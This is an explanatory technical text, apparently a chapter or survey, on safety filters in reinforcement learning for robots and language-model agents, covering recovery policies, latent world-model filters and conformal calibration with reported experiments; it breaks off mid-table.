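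These failure rates don't include failures during pre-training, which took 50,000 steps for the navigation task, 500,000 for the walking robot and 1 million for the hand. SQRL makes it safer to learn a second task, but the agent still has to fail while learning the first.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

In Recovery RL's composite policy, the recovery policy replaces any proposed action whose risk score is above ε. The recovery policy can brake even if the task policy never would, so this approach avoids the sampling problem that masking has.

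The program doesn't check the recovery policy's action before the agent executes it, so the agent can act unsafely if the recovery policy is poorly trained or no safe action exists. The critic's risk estimates determine when the recovery policy takes over and are also used to train it, so an error in the critic can both trigger the recovery policy at the wrong time and train it to choose the wrong actions. If the critic overestimates risk, the recovery policy takes over too often and the agent makes little progress on its task.

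### Why the task policy learns from the action it proposed

When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy has proposed one action and the agent has executed another. Suppose the task policy proposes holding in (4,6), the recovery policy brakes, and the car covers three cells and reaches (3,3). The program could record this step in two ways:

- with the executed action: braking in (4,6) earns 3 and leads to (3,3)
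- with the proposed action: holding in (4,6) earns 3 and leads to (3,3)

The record with the executed action is accurate but contains no information about holding. If the task policy's Q-function overestimates the value of holding, the data does not correct the error. The task policy then keeps proposing to hold, and the recovery policy keeps replacing that action.

The record with the proposed action accurately describes the car and the recovery policy together, though not the car alone, and the two together are the environment in which the task policy acts. The estimated value of holding now falls to that of braking, so the policy learns that it gains nothing by proposing to hold. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the agent rarely succeeded at the block-lifting task without this *action relabelling*.

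The safety critic and the recovery policy need the executed action instead. If the critic learned that holding in (4,6) leads to (3,3), it would score holding as safe, and the program would stop overruling that action.

Relabelling gives holding and braking in (4,6) exactly the same result, so the task policy has no reason to prefer braking. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem, called *action aliasing*, for filters that correct actions. If the filter maps most proposed actions to the same executed action early in training, the estimated values stop depending on the action and learning can stall. The paper's remedy is a small penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the nearest one that the filter would leave unchanged.

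Aliasing also matters if the designer removes the filter after training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), policies trained with only a filter performed well while it was active but much worse without it. Policies trained with both a filter and a reward for safe behaviour still performed well without the filter.

If the filter stays in place, the task policy should train with it. *FAITH* reports lower reward and slightly lower safety when the task policy did not learn to account for the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter that guarantees safety need not reduce the best performance an agent can reach. However, a learned filter that blocks safe actions can still exclude the best policy.

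### Recovery RL's experiments

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. Four are navigation tasks, and in one of them the agent sees its maze only as an image. The other two are the block-lifting tasks, one of which has a second arm moving nearby.

The paper compares the method with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods, including SQRL, Lagrangian relaxation and a fixed penalty for violations. All the agents used SAC to learn the task, and every method with a safety critic started from the same offline data. The comparison therefore mainly tests how each method uses the critic.

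The main measure was (successes + 1) / (violations + 1) over all of training, averaged over ten runs. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. This measure exaggerates differences when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and 50.5 if it has one. Recovery RL still does well when successes and violations are counted separately. It was among the safest methods in every task, and it had about as many successes as the next best method, or more, in every task except the one with the moving arm.

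In the navigation tasks, Recovery RL beat the other methods both with the recovery policy trained directly on the critic (model-free) and with the planner (model-based). In the block-lifting tasks, it clearly beat them only with the planner, which looked 15 steps ahead.

The table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
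|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

When the gripper lifted a block without the moving arm nearby, the critic flagged almost every violation in advance, but the recovery policy could not prevent them. Some of these warnings may have come too late for any policy to help. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the warnings could be used to call a human supervisor instead, which would work only if the supervisor had time to react. On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

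The surgical robot had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles, using only an overhead camera image. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method. The evidence is more limited than in simulation, because each method was run only three times and Recovery RL was compared only with Lagrangian relaxation and an unconstrained agent.

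### Starting with a safe recovery policy

A newer method avoids relying on a recovery policy that is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data, called the *prior policy*. Their method, SOOPER, executes the task policy's action only if

cost so far + predicted cost if the prior policy takes over after this action < budget

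Both costs are discounted. If the prior policy always brakes, the car can hold its speed in (4,10), because braking afterwards still stops it in time. In (4,6), the prior policy has to take over immediately. The predicted cost includes a penalty wherever several learned models of the environment disagree, so the prior policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar situations.

SOOPER also replaces action relabelling. It trains the task policy in a learned model of the environment and ends each run as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid handing over whenever it can safely earn more by itself.

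Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe and that the uncertainty estimates cover the true environment. If either assumption fails, the hand-over may come too late or lead to unsafe behaviour.

In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. The limit applies to the total cost of an episode, so staying within it does not guarantee that the car never touches a tyre.

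### Correcting the action with a receding-horizon critic

A filter that corrects actions changes each one as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses such a filter during and after training. Its critic predicts whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next H steps.

A state gets the label 1 if the robot doesn't fall within H steps and 0 if it does. H therefore has the same role as the fear radius in Intrinsic Fear, but unsafe states further from the fall count less, with a weight in the loss of 0.95^n at n steps before the fall (0.28 for n = 25). Other terms in the loss limit how fast the score may drop along safe runs and how much it may change when its input changes slightly.

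As in Intrinsic Fear, the program stores safe and unsafe examples separately so that the critic doesn't forget old failures. It draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe buffer. Ju and colleagues interpret the critic's score as a probability of survival, but this sampling makes the score too low. Ignoring the weights for distant failures, a state with an average risk of falling would score only 20%, however rare falls are.

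The program trains five critics and averages the lowest 40% of their scores, which means the two most pessimistic ones. It then compares the score of the proposed action with a minimum, halfway between the previous step's score and a fixed margin of 0.5. If the previous score was 0.9, the minimum is 0.7. An action that scores 0.5 therefore has a shortfall m of 0.2, and the filter changes it to:

corrected action = proposed action + m · g / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

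Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement between the critics, and λ is 1,000. For a one-dimensional action and a gradient of 2, the correction is 0.2 · 2 / 4 = 0.1. The σ term makes almost no difference here.

That term matters when the gradient is close to zero. With g = 0.001, the correction would be 200 without disagreement, which no motor could execute, but is about 2.2 with σ = 0.3. Disagreement lowers the pessimistic score, so the filter intervenes sooner, but it also makes the correction smaller.

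The formula returns an action even when none is safe, because it allows the corrected action to score below the minimum. It also assumes that the score changes linearly with the action, which is accurate only for small changes to the action. If the gradient has the wrong sign, the correction pushes the robot towards a fall.

Ju and colleagues add an *anticipation loss* to the task policy's training to keep the filter's corrections small. This loss is the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected action. The policy learns to output actions closer to the corrected ones, which also reduces action aliasing.

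### Results on a four-legged robot

Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in its actions or pushes twice as strong as in training. They compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with PPO plus a learned control barrier function.

PPO's success rate collapsed even with infrequent random action errors, while both filtered agents remained much more reliable. Pushes reduced every method's success more gradually. The receding-horizon method performed best overall under both kinds of disturbance. These tests measure how robust the trained robot is, so they don't show how many falls the filter prevented during training.

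Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls, in the tests with pushes.

| Measure | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

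The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but raised more false alarms. At 50 steps per second, a warning 30 steps ahead gives the robot 0.6 seconds to react. The new critic's error rates imply an accuracy of at least 85%, which is hard to reconcile with the 62% reported for both methods on flat ground.

With a horizon of one step (H = 1), the filter reacted too late to strong disturbances. With H = 50, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. Of the four horizons tested (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results. However, the paper's list of settings gives H = 5, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

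### Agents that adapt without retraining

An agent that uses *in-context reinforcement learning* adapts to a new task without updating its networks. Its policy receives a record of earlier episodes as part of its input, and its behaviour changes as this record grows. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety filter to such an agent. The critic's weights are also fixed, but its scores can change because it receives a compressed version of the same record.

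The filter works with a cost budget for each episode. For every candidate action, it computes a margin:

margin = remaining budget − predicted future cost

An action's predicted cost is the highest estimate from four critics, and its margin is the remaining budget minus that cost. A positive margin leaves the action's weight unchanged, and a negative one multiplies it by exp(margin). If the remaining budget is 3 and the policy proposes three actions with predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent picks them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

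This *soft* filter can therefore execute an action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. A *hard* version discards such actions and, if that rules out every action, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The two performed similarly in most tasks. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because, in the hard one, a small error in the critic can switch an action from permitted to forbidden.

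They added the soft filter to SCARED, an agent that already learns to respect a budget during pre-training, and tested it on five simulated tasks. In three of them, the agent has to find a goal and avoid obstacles that it can't see. The obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map during training, but were near the edges during testing. In the other two tasks, the agent has to run at new target speeds. The table shows the average change from adding the filter, over a range of budgets.

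| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid room | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | +36% | −2% |
| Car | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

The filter improved both measures substantially in two tasks. With the point robot and the car, it mainly increased the reward, and the filtered agent had higher costs than SCARED in the first episodes, when its record contained little information about the obstacles. In HalfCheetah, the filtered agent was much safer but earned much less reward. Kwon and colleagues link this to the learned model of the environment, which was least accurate in that task.

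They prove a limit on how much the margin can shrink from one step to the next, but the limit depends on the errors of the critic and the environment model. The critic was not pessimistic enough in 10% to 30% of the steps checked, where its estimate was lower than the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate for what followed. The filter used in the experiments also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, before it computes the margin. An agent with 10 units left can therefore choose an action with a predicted cost of 12 without the filter reducing that action's weight.

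## Building the safety model from camera images and other learned representations

The braking car's failure set is easy to define because the car's distance from the wall is known. Other failures are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles, small round sweets, without spilling any. Anyone can see in a photo whether there are sweets on the table. A formula that predicts the spill would need the position of every sweet, including those hidden from the camera inside the bag, and a physical model of how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table interact. The robot can also make a spill unavoidable before any sweets fall, for example by yanking up the closed end of the bag.

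### World models

A small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A *world model* replaces the image with a more useful description and learns how actions change it. It has two parts:

- The *encoder* turns the current image, usually together with information from earlier ones, into a list of numbers z, called the *latent state*.
- The *transition model* predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the action a.

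Recorded runs are enough to train both parts, because they include the camera images that followed each action. A program can then apply the transition model repeatedly to predict a whole run without moving the robot. Researchers call this *imagination*.

The encoder needs earlier images because a single one can hide a danger. A photo of the braking car shows its distance from the wall but not its speed, so (1,5) and (4,5) look the same, although the first is recoverable and the second is a dead end. Even with enough images, the encoder may discard important information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that a latent state can hold enough information to predict reward but not to choose a safe action. No later training can make up for this because, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a filter can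 distinguish only what the encoder keeps.

### Planning back to familiar states

An early method of this kind is Latent Space Safe Sets, which Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, tested on images. Its encoder compresses each image to 32 numbers. Two classifiers then learn from the latent states of recorded runs:

- The constraint classifier estimates the probability that a state violates the constraint.
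- The safe-set classifier estimates whether the agent has previously completed the task from that state.

At every step, the agent simulates at least 1,000 action sequences, each three to five steps long, and repeatedly refines the best ones. As in Quessy and colleagues' method, described earlier, a plan must carry a low risk of a violation and end in the safe set. The safe-set condition serves the same purpose as a safety critic, because a plan without violations could still end in a dead end. If no plan qualifies, the agent relaxes the safe-set condition and searches again, so the plan it chooses may end outside the safe set.

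The table shows results from training on two simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the other, a robot pushes three blocks forward without letting any fall off the table. Recovery RL learned from the same images and started with a policy that imitated the demonstrations.

| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
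|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 87% | 10% | 65% | 11% |
| LS3 without the safe set | 74% | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| Recovery RL | 47% | 14% | 47% | 5% |

The safe set more than halved violations in the reaching task, and in the pushing task it mainly helped the robot succeed. Recovery RL had fewer violations than LS3 in the pushing task, probably because it made less progress and so spent less time near the edge. Its settings also made it a weak baseline. Wilcox and colleagues chose the best of three or four combinations of settings for each task, and in the reaching task this was γ = 0.55 with a risk threshold of 0.7. Under the risk equation, an action that is certain to cause a failure one step later then has a risk of only 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the filter allows it.

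Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on a real surgical robot. The robot held one end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. It therefore had to predict from images how the rest of the cable would bend. The training data consisted of 420 successful demonstrations and 150 partly random runs. Over three training runs, LS3 soon completed the task faster than the demonstrator. It also violated the constraint less often than Recovery RL and an agent trained with a penalty, neither of which learned the task.

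However, the safe set is tied to one task, so a new task needs new successful demonstrations.

### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy separate safety from the task. Their latent safety filter can supervise any policy, including a person with a remote control. It takes four steps to build and use:

1. **Train the world model.** For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 with a spill. The encoder was a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary images, so only the transition model had to learn from these runs.
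2. **Fit a failure classifier.** People labelled the recorded images in which sweets had visibly spilled. A small network ℓ(z) learned to give safe latent states a positive score and failures a negative one.
3. **Train a worst-case critic in imagination.** The program encodes a recorded image, imagines a short run from there, and applies the discounted reachability update with ℓ(z) as the margin. A safe policy learns at the same time to choose the actions that the critic scores highest.
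4. **Filter actions at run time.** The world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If the critic's score for that state is at or below a small positive limit, the robot executes the safe policy's action instead.

The filter combines the two representations of danger, a set model and a critic. The set model is a classifier that covers only the failure set, because people can label only what they can see. The critic extends this set to dead ends, the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Nobody has to record recoveries close to these states, because the safe policy is trained to recover on trajectories simulated by the learned world model.

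In one simulated task, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it may touch, push and tilt but must not topple. In a recorded failure of 28 steps, the critic rated the state as unsafe from step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the critic against an exact answer using a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. The filter received the car's heading and an image from above. It wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a filter given the car's exact position. Starting from 250 recoverable states, the image-based filter's safe policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases, and the other filter's policy did so in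 246.

After all right turns were removed from the training data, the filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent the crash. Other critics become conservative in the same way when their training data lacks recoveries.

In the block-lifting task, the filter supervised a policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. The table compares the filter with a risk critic that used the same world model and classifier, across 50 starting positions.

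| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk critic's threshold nearly stopped the robot from working but prevented only three more failures. The latent safety filter avoided this trade-off, although it had only one fewer safety failure in 50 runs than the stricter risk critic.

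The tests with the real bag of sweets are more persuasive. The researchers deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed from the inside. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

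The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, but the transition model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

The same laboratory later replaced the abrupt switch to the safe policy with the smoother barrier filter described earlier. This version scores actions directly instead of first predicting the next latent state, so Nakamura and colleagues can evaluate thousands of candidate actions in 10 milliseconds. Latent filters have also been used on robots other than arms. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested a vision-only filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk around obstacles.

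None of these filters is proven safe, because the world model, the classifier and the critic can all be wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes latent filters as empirical safeguards without strict guarantees.

### Imagined futures that wrongly look safe

A world model makes predictions even when it has no relevant training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that had never entered a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A critic trained on these simulated runs learns that driving into the region is safe.

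The search for the safest action tends to pick out these errors, as it does with unrecorded actions in offline training. They are also hard to detect from the predicted state alone, because the state after the jump resembles states in the training data and only the step that led to it is unfamiliar.

The remedy, called UNISafe, is to treat an unfamiliar step as a failure. Five or more small networks learn to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution. The program measures how much they disagree:

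u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If two networks both predict a 50% chance of each of two outcomes, the two terms are equal and u = 0. If one network predicts the first outcome with a 100% chance and the other predicts the second with a 100% chance, their average is still 50% for each outcome, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so u = 0.69. The measure therefore reflects a lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the outcome.

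The program then replaces the classifier's score with a new margin:

new margin = min( ℓ(z), κ · (u_max − u) )

The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the limit u_max. The constant κ sets the scale. As before, the critic extends this larger failure set backwards, so the robot also avoids states that would inevitably lead to unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues choose u_max using recorded runs held out of training, so that nearly all steps in nearly all of these runs stay below it. This limits how often the filter rejects a familiar step, but doesn't guarantee that it will catch an unfamiliar one.

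### How much the uncertainty measure helps

The benefit depends on how many dangerous runs the data contain. In a simulated steering task, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 runs by a careful expert with a varying number of random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. The table shows the critic's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states so that guessing would score 50%.

| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
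|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The uncertainty measure allowed the filter to learn something useful from data with no random runs and no crashes, but it no longer made a difference once the data included 500 random runs.

In a harder simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 starting positions.

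| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Original filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Original filter with a penalty on unfamiliar actions | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| UNISafe, ignorance and randomness combined | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but it intervened in 38% of steps instead of 7%. Combining uncertainty due to ignorance with uncertainty due to randomness made the robot slightly safer but much less likely to finish its task. The penalty, which resembles the one in Tabbara and Sibai's conservative barrier, did not reduce failures. Seo and colleagues explain that the penalty shifts all the critic's scores, so zero no longer marks the boundary of the unsafe set.

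An unreliable filter can increase failures. For a policy trained by imitation, the failure rate rose from 44% without a filter to 51% with the original filter. UNISafe reduced it to 15%, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%.

The largest improvement came on a real robot playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without making it collapse. The data contained 480 successful runs, 90 collapses and 150 runs without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the original filter, compared with 8% with UNISafe. A filter could pass this test by stopping every movement, so the result provides little evidence about how conservative UNISafe is. In a separate demonstration, however, a person pulled out a block while UNISafe was active. The tower always had the same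 arrangement, and the filter can't yet be used with a different one.

UNISafe can detect some situations that it can't handle. If even the safe policy's action leads to an unfamiliar prediction, the robot stops and waits for a person. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a fast car can't stop instantly.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, in which case u is low and the filter does not detect the error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore compares each prediction with what the robot observes afterwards. If recent errors were large, the filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and uses the lowest safety score among them. The filter can then respond to errors that leave u low, but only after the model has started making them.

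### Showing the robot what to avoid

All the filters so far have a fixed constraint, and a new constraint requires a new classifier and a new critic. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the constraint with an image while the robot is working. For example, a user who doesn't want a robot to sweep chocolates into one corner of a table shows it a picture of chocolates in that corner.

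The critic receives two latent states, one for the current situation and one for the forbidden image. Its margin depends on how similar they are, and the robot must keep this similarity below a limit. Training uses random images from the recorded data as the forbidden ones, so the critic learns to work for any of them.

The world model's latent states are a poor basis for this comparison, because two images can be similar in ways that don't matter for safety. AnySafe therefore trains another small network to convert the latent states into a form in which similarity reflects, for instance, how close the objects' positions are. In a simulated steering task, the critic rated 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it, compared with 4% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. AnySafe's safe policy avoided the obstacle from 92% of recoverable starting states, and the fixed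 filter's policy did so from 91%.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested the sweeping task on a real arm, with 30 recorded movements towards various forbidden regions. AnySafe kept the objects away more reliably than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the image showed a place between two of these regions, only AnySafe detected the danger.

AnySafe works only for images like those in its training data. It also needs graded labels, which came from the positions of the objects in the image. Such labels are easy to produce for chocolates on a table but not for a spill. A spill has no simple measurement, which was the reason for using images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues a related idea, with constraints given in words.

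### Language-model agents

The observation can also be text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for agents that run on large language models. The usual safeguards block harmful actions, but blocking doesn't help if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their method, ReGuard, trains a small language model as a worst-case critic that also supplies a replacement action. The margin measures real outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget.

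In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A filter given the exact state succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. A monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash warned too late for recovery. ReGuard still overestimated safety, detecting only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery failed. In a shopping test, it kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o, a much larger model. Pandya and colleagues note that training needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many tasks for such agents lack.

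*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a similar critic to the text a language model is writing. The method predicts offensive responses before the offensive words appear and adjusts the model's latent state to steer away from them.

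## Setting the threshold and checking whether the model can be trusted

A safety filter refuses an action when the action's score crosses a threshold, so the designer must choose the threshold and check how reliable the scores are. Srinivasan and colleagues tried two thresholds ε on SQRL's lava-pit task. The agent took the long way around the pits with ε = 0.05 and crossed the narrow bridge between them with ε = 0.2. The threshold changes how much risk the agent takes, but the agent stays within the chosen level of risk only under certain conditions.

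### What SQRL's guarantee assumes

The proof that SQRL keeps the discounted failure probability below ε applies to every policy the agent tries while it learns its new task. It rests on four assumptions, which Srinivasan and colleagues do not impose in their experiments:

1. The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. Failures are not too rare. An action leads to a given failure state either with a probability above ε or never.
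3. The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that occur later.
4. Every state outside the failure set has an action with some chance of leading to another such state.

The bound depends mostly on the first assumption. If the critic gives the filtered policy's exact discounted failure probability, and the agent takes only actions that score below ε, then that probability is below ε by definition. But a neural network's scores are never exact. In the Recovery RL experiments on a surgical robot, a critic trained with the same equation missed every violation.

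The third assumption usually fails too, because an agent learning a new task has to behave in new ways. For example, when SQRL's walking robot moves at its new speed, it may get into positions that aren't in its pre-training data.

The second assumption holds in any deterministic environment, where every probability is 0 or 1. It fails on the icy road, where driving fast carries a 1% chance of a crash at each step. The proof uses this assumption to conclude that the filter refuses every action that can cause an immediate failure. Because of discounting, that conclusion requires the probability of immediate failure to be above ε/γ, about 14% rather than 10% for SQRL's default settings.

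Dead ends can break the fourth assumption. Even when it holds, every action may still score far above ε, for example if braking on ice has only a 1% chance of preventing a crash.

Anisimov and colleagues obtain a firmer guarantee by having the designer label every unsafe action in advance, rather than having the program learn the labels. The program then computes a region of network weights in which the policy's preferred action is always permitted, and moves the weights back into this region after each update. The guarantee covers only the original task, not the new one the agent is learning, and the tests were on small grid worlds.

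### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold without requiring an accurate critic. The designer collects n unsafe actions that played no part in training and computes the critic's score for each. To accept at most a fraction δ of unsafe actions, the designer sets the threshold to the kth smallest of these scores, where

k = δ · (n + 1), rounded down

The filter blocks any action that scores at or above the threshold. With 99 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, k is 5. If the five smallest scores are 0.12, 0.19, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38, the threshold is 0.38.

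Suppose the agent proposes another unsafe action from the same distribution. Counting this one, there are 100 unsafe actions, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. It can score below 0.38 only if it is one of the five lowest, so the probability of this is at most 5%. This argument requires the scores to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

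Only the critic's ranking of actions matters, so its scores don't have to be probabilities, and discounting does no harm. The guarantee is the same for a poor critic as for a good one. But a poor critic gives some unsafe actions very low scores, which forces the threshold down, so the filter also blocks many safe actions.

A lower limit requires more data. For a limit of 0.1%, the designer must collect at least 999 unsafe actions. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 actions the designer might have collected, and for one particular set the true rate is usually between 2% and 9%. It is also a share of unsafe actions rather than episodes, so if the agent proposes 20 unsafe actions in an episode, the filter may accept one of them on average.

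In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated two filters on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. One filter used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill.

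Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills and a target of 12%, so the threshold was the sixth smallest predicted probability. They then tested each filter in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Filter | Threshold | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both filters missed spills at close to the target rate. The camera-only filter achieved this by stopping 82% of harmless movements, because it couldn't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

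### When the agent's behaviour changes

Learning breaks exchangeability because it changes which actions the agent takes. Suppose the 99 unsafe actions come from slow drivers, and the agent then learns to drive faster. If a fifth of its unsafe actions happen at speeds where the critic scores every unsafe action below 0.38, the filter accepts at least 20% of unsafe actions instead of 5%. Training can raise this share further, because the risky actions that still earn reward are the ones the filter misses.

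One remedy is to add a safety margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes the distance that keeps the current policy safe and increases it enough to cover the effect of the next update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset to its threshold. The margin has to grow with the size of the change in behaviour.

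Another remedy is to limit how much each update changes the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and estimates a new policy's risk by reweighting the old data. Suppose the safe policy accelerates 10% of the time and a fifth of those accelerations violate the constraint, for a total risk of 2%. If a new policy accelerates 30% of the time, each acceleration in the old data gets three times the weight, so the new policy's estimated risk is 6%.

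Estimating the risk of many policies this way and picking the least conservative one that looks safe favours policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate. Prinster and colleagues instead start near the safe policy and gradually raise the limit on the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. They stop before the estimated risk, with a correction for limited data, exceeds the tolerance. They prove that this controls the risk with finite data. Their experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological sequences, but not robots.

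For a robot, small changes add up over an episode. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, prove that if the new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as the old one did, then

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability · α^T

where T is the number of steps. With an old failure probability of 0.1% and α = 1.05, the bound is 0.27% for 20 steps and 13% for 100. For 200 steps it exceeds 100% and so provides no information.

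The designer could also recalibrate after every update. This requires new unsafe actions from the latest policy, which a cautious agent rarely produces.

### How much a representation forces a filter to refuse

The bottle experiment shows that a filter's conservatism depends on how it represents the situation. The November 2026 study *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures this effect using recorded transitions labelled safe or unsafe. It groups transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. The representation doesn't distinguish these safe transitions from unsafe ones at this level of detail.

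| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions | Decision if no miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 0 | Accept |
| D | 10 | 8 | Refuse |

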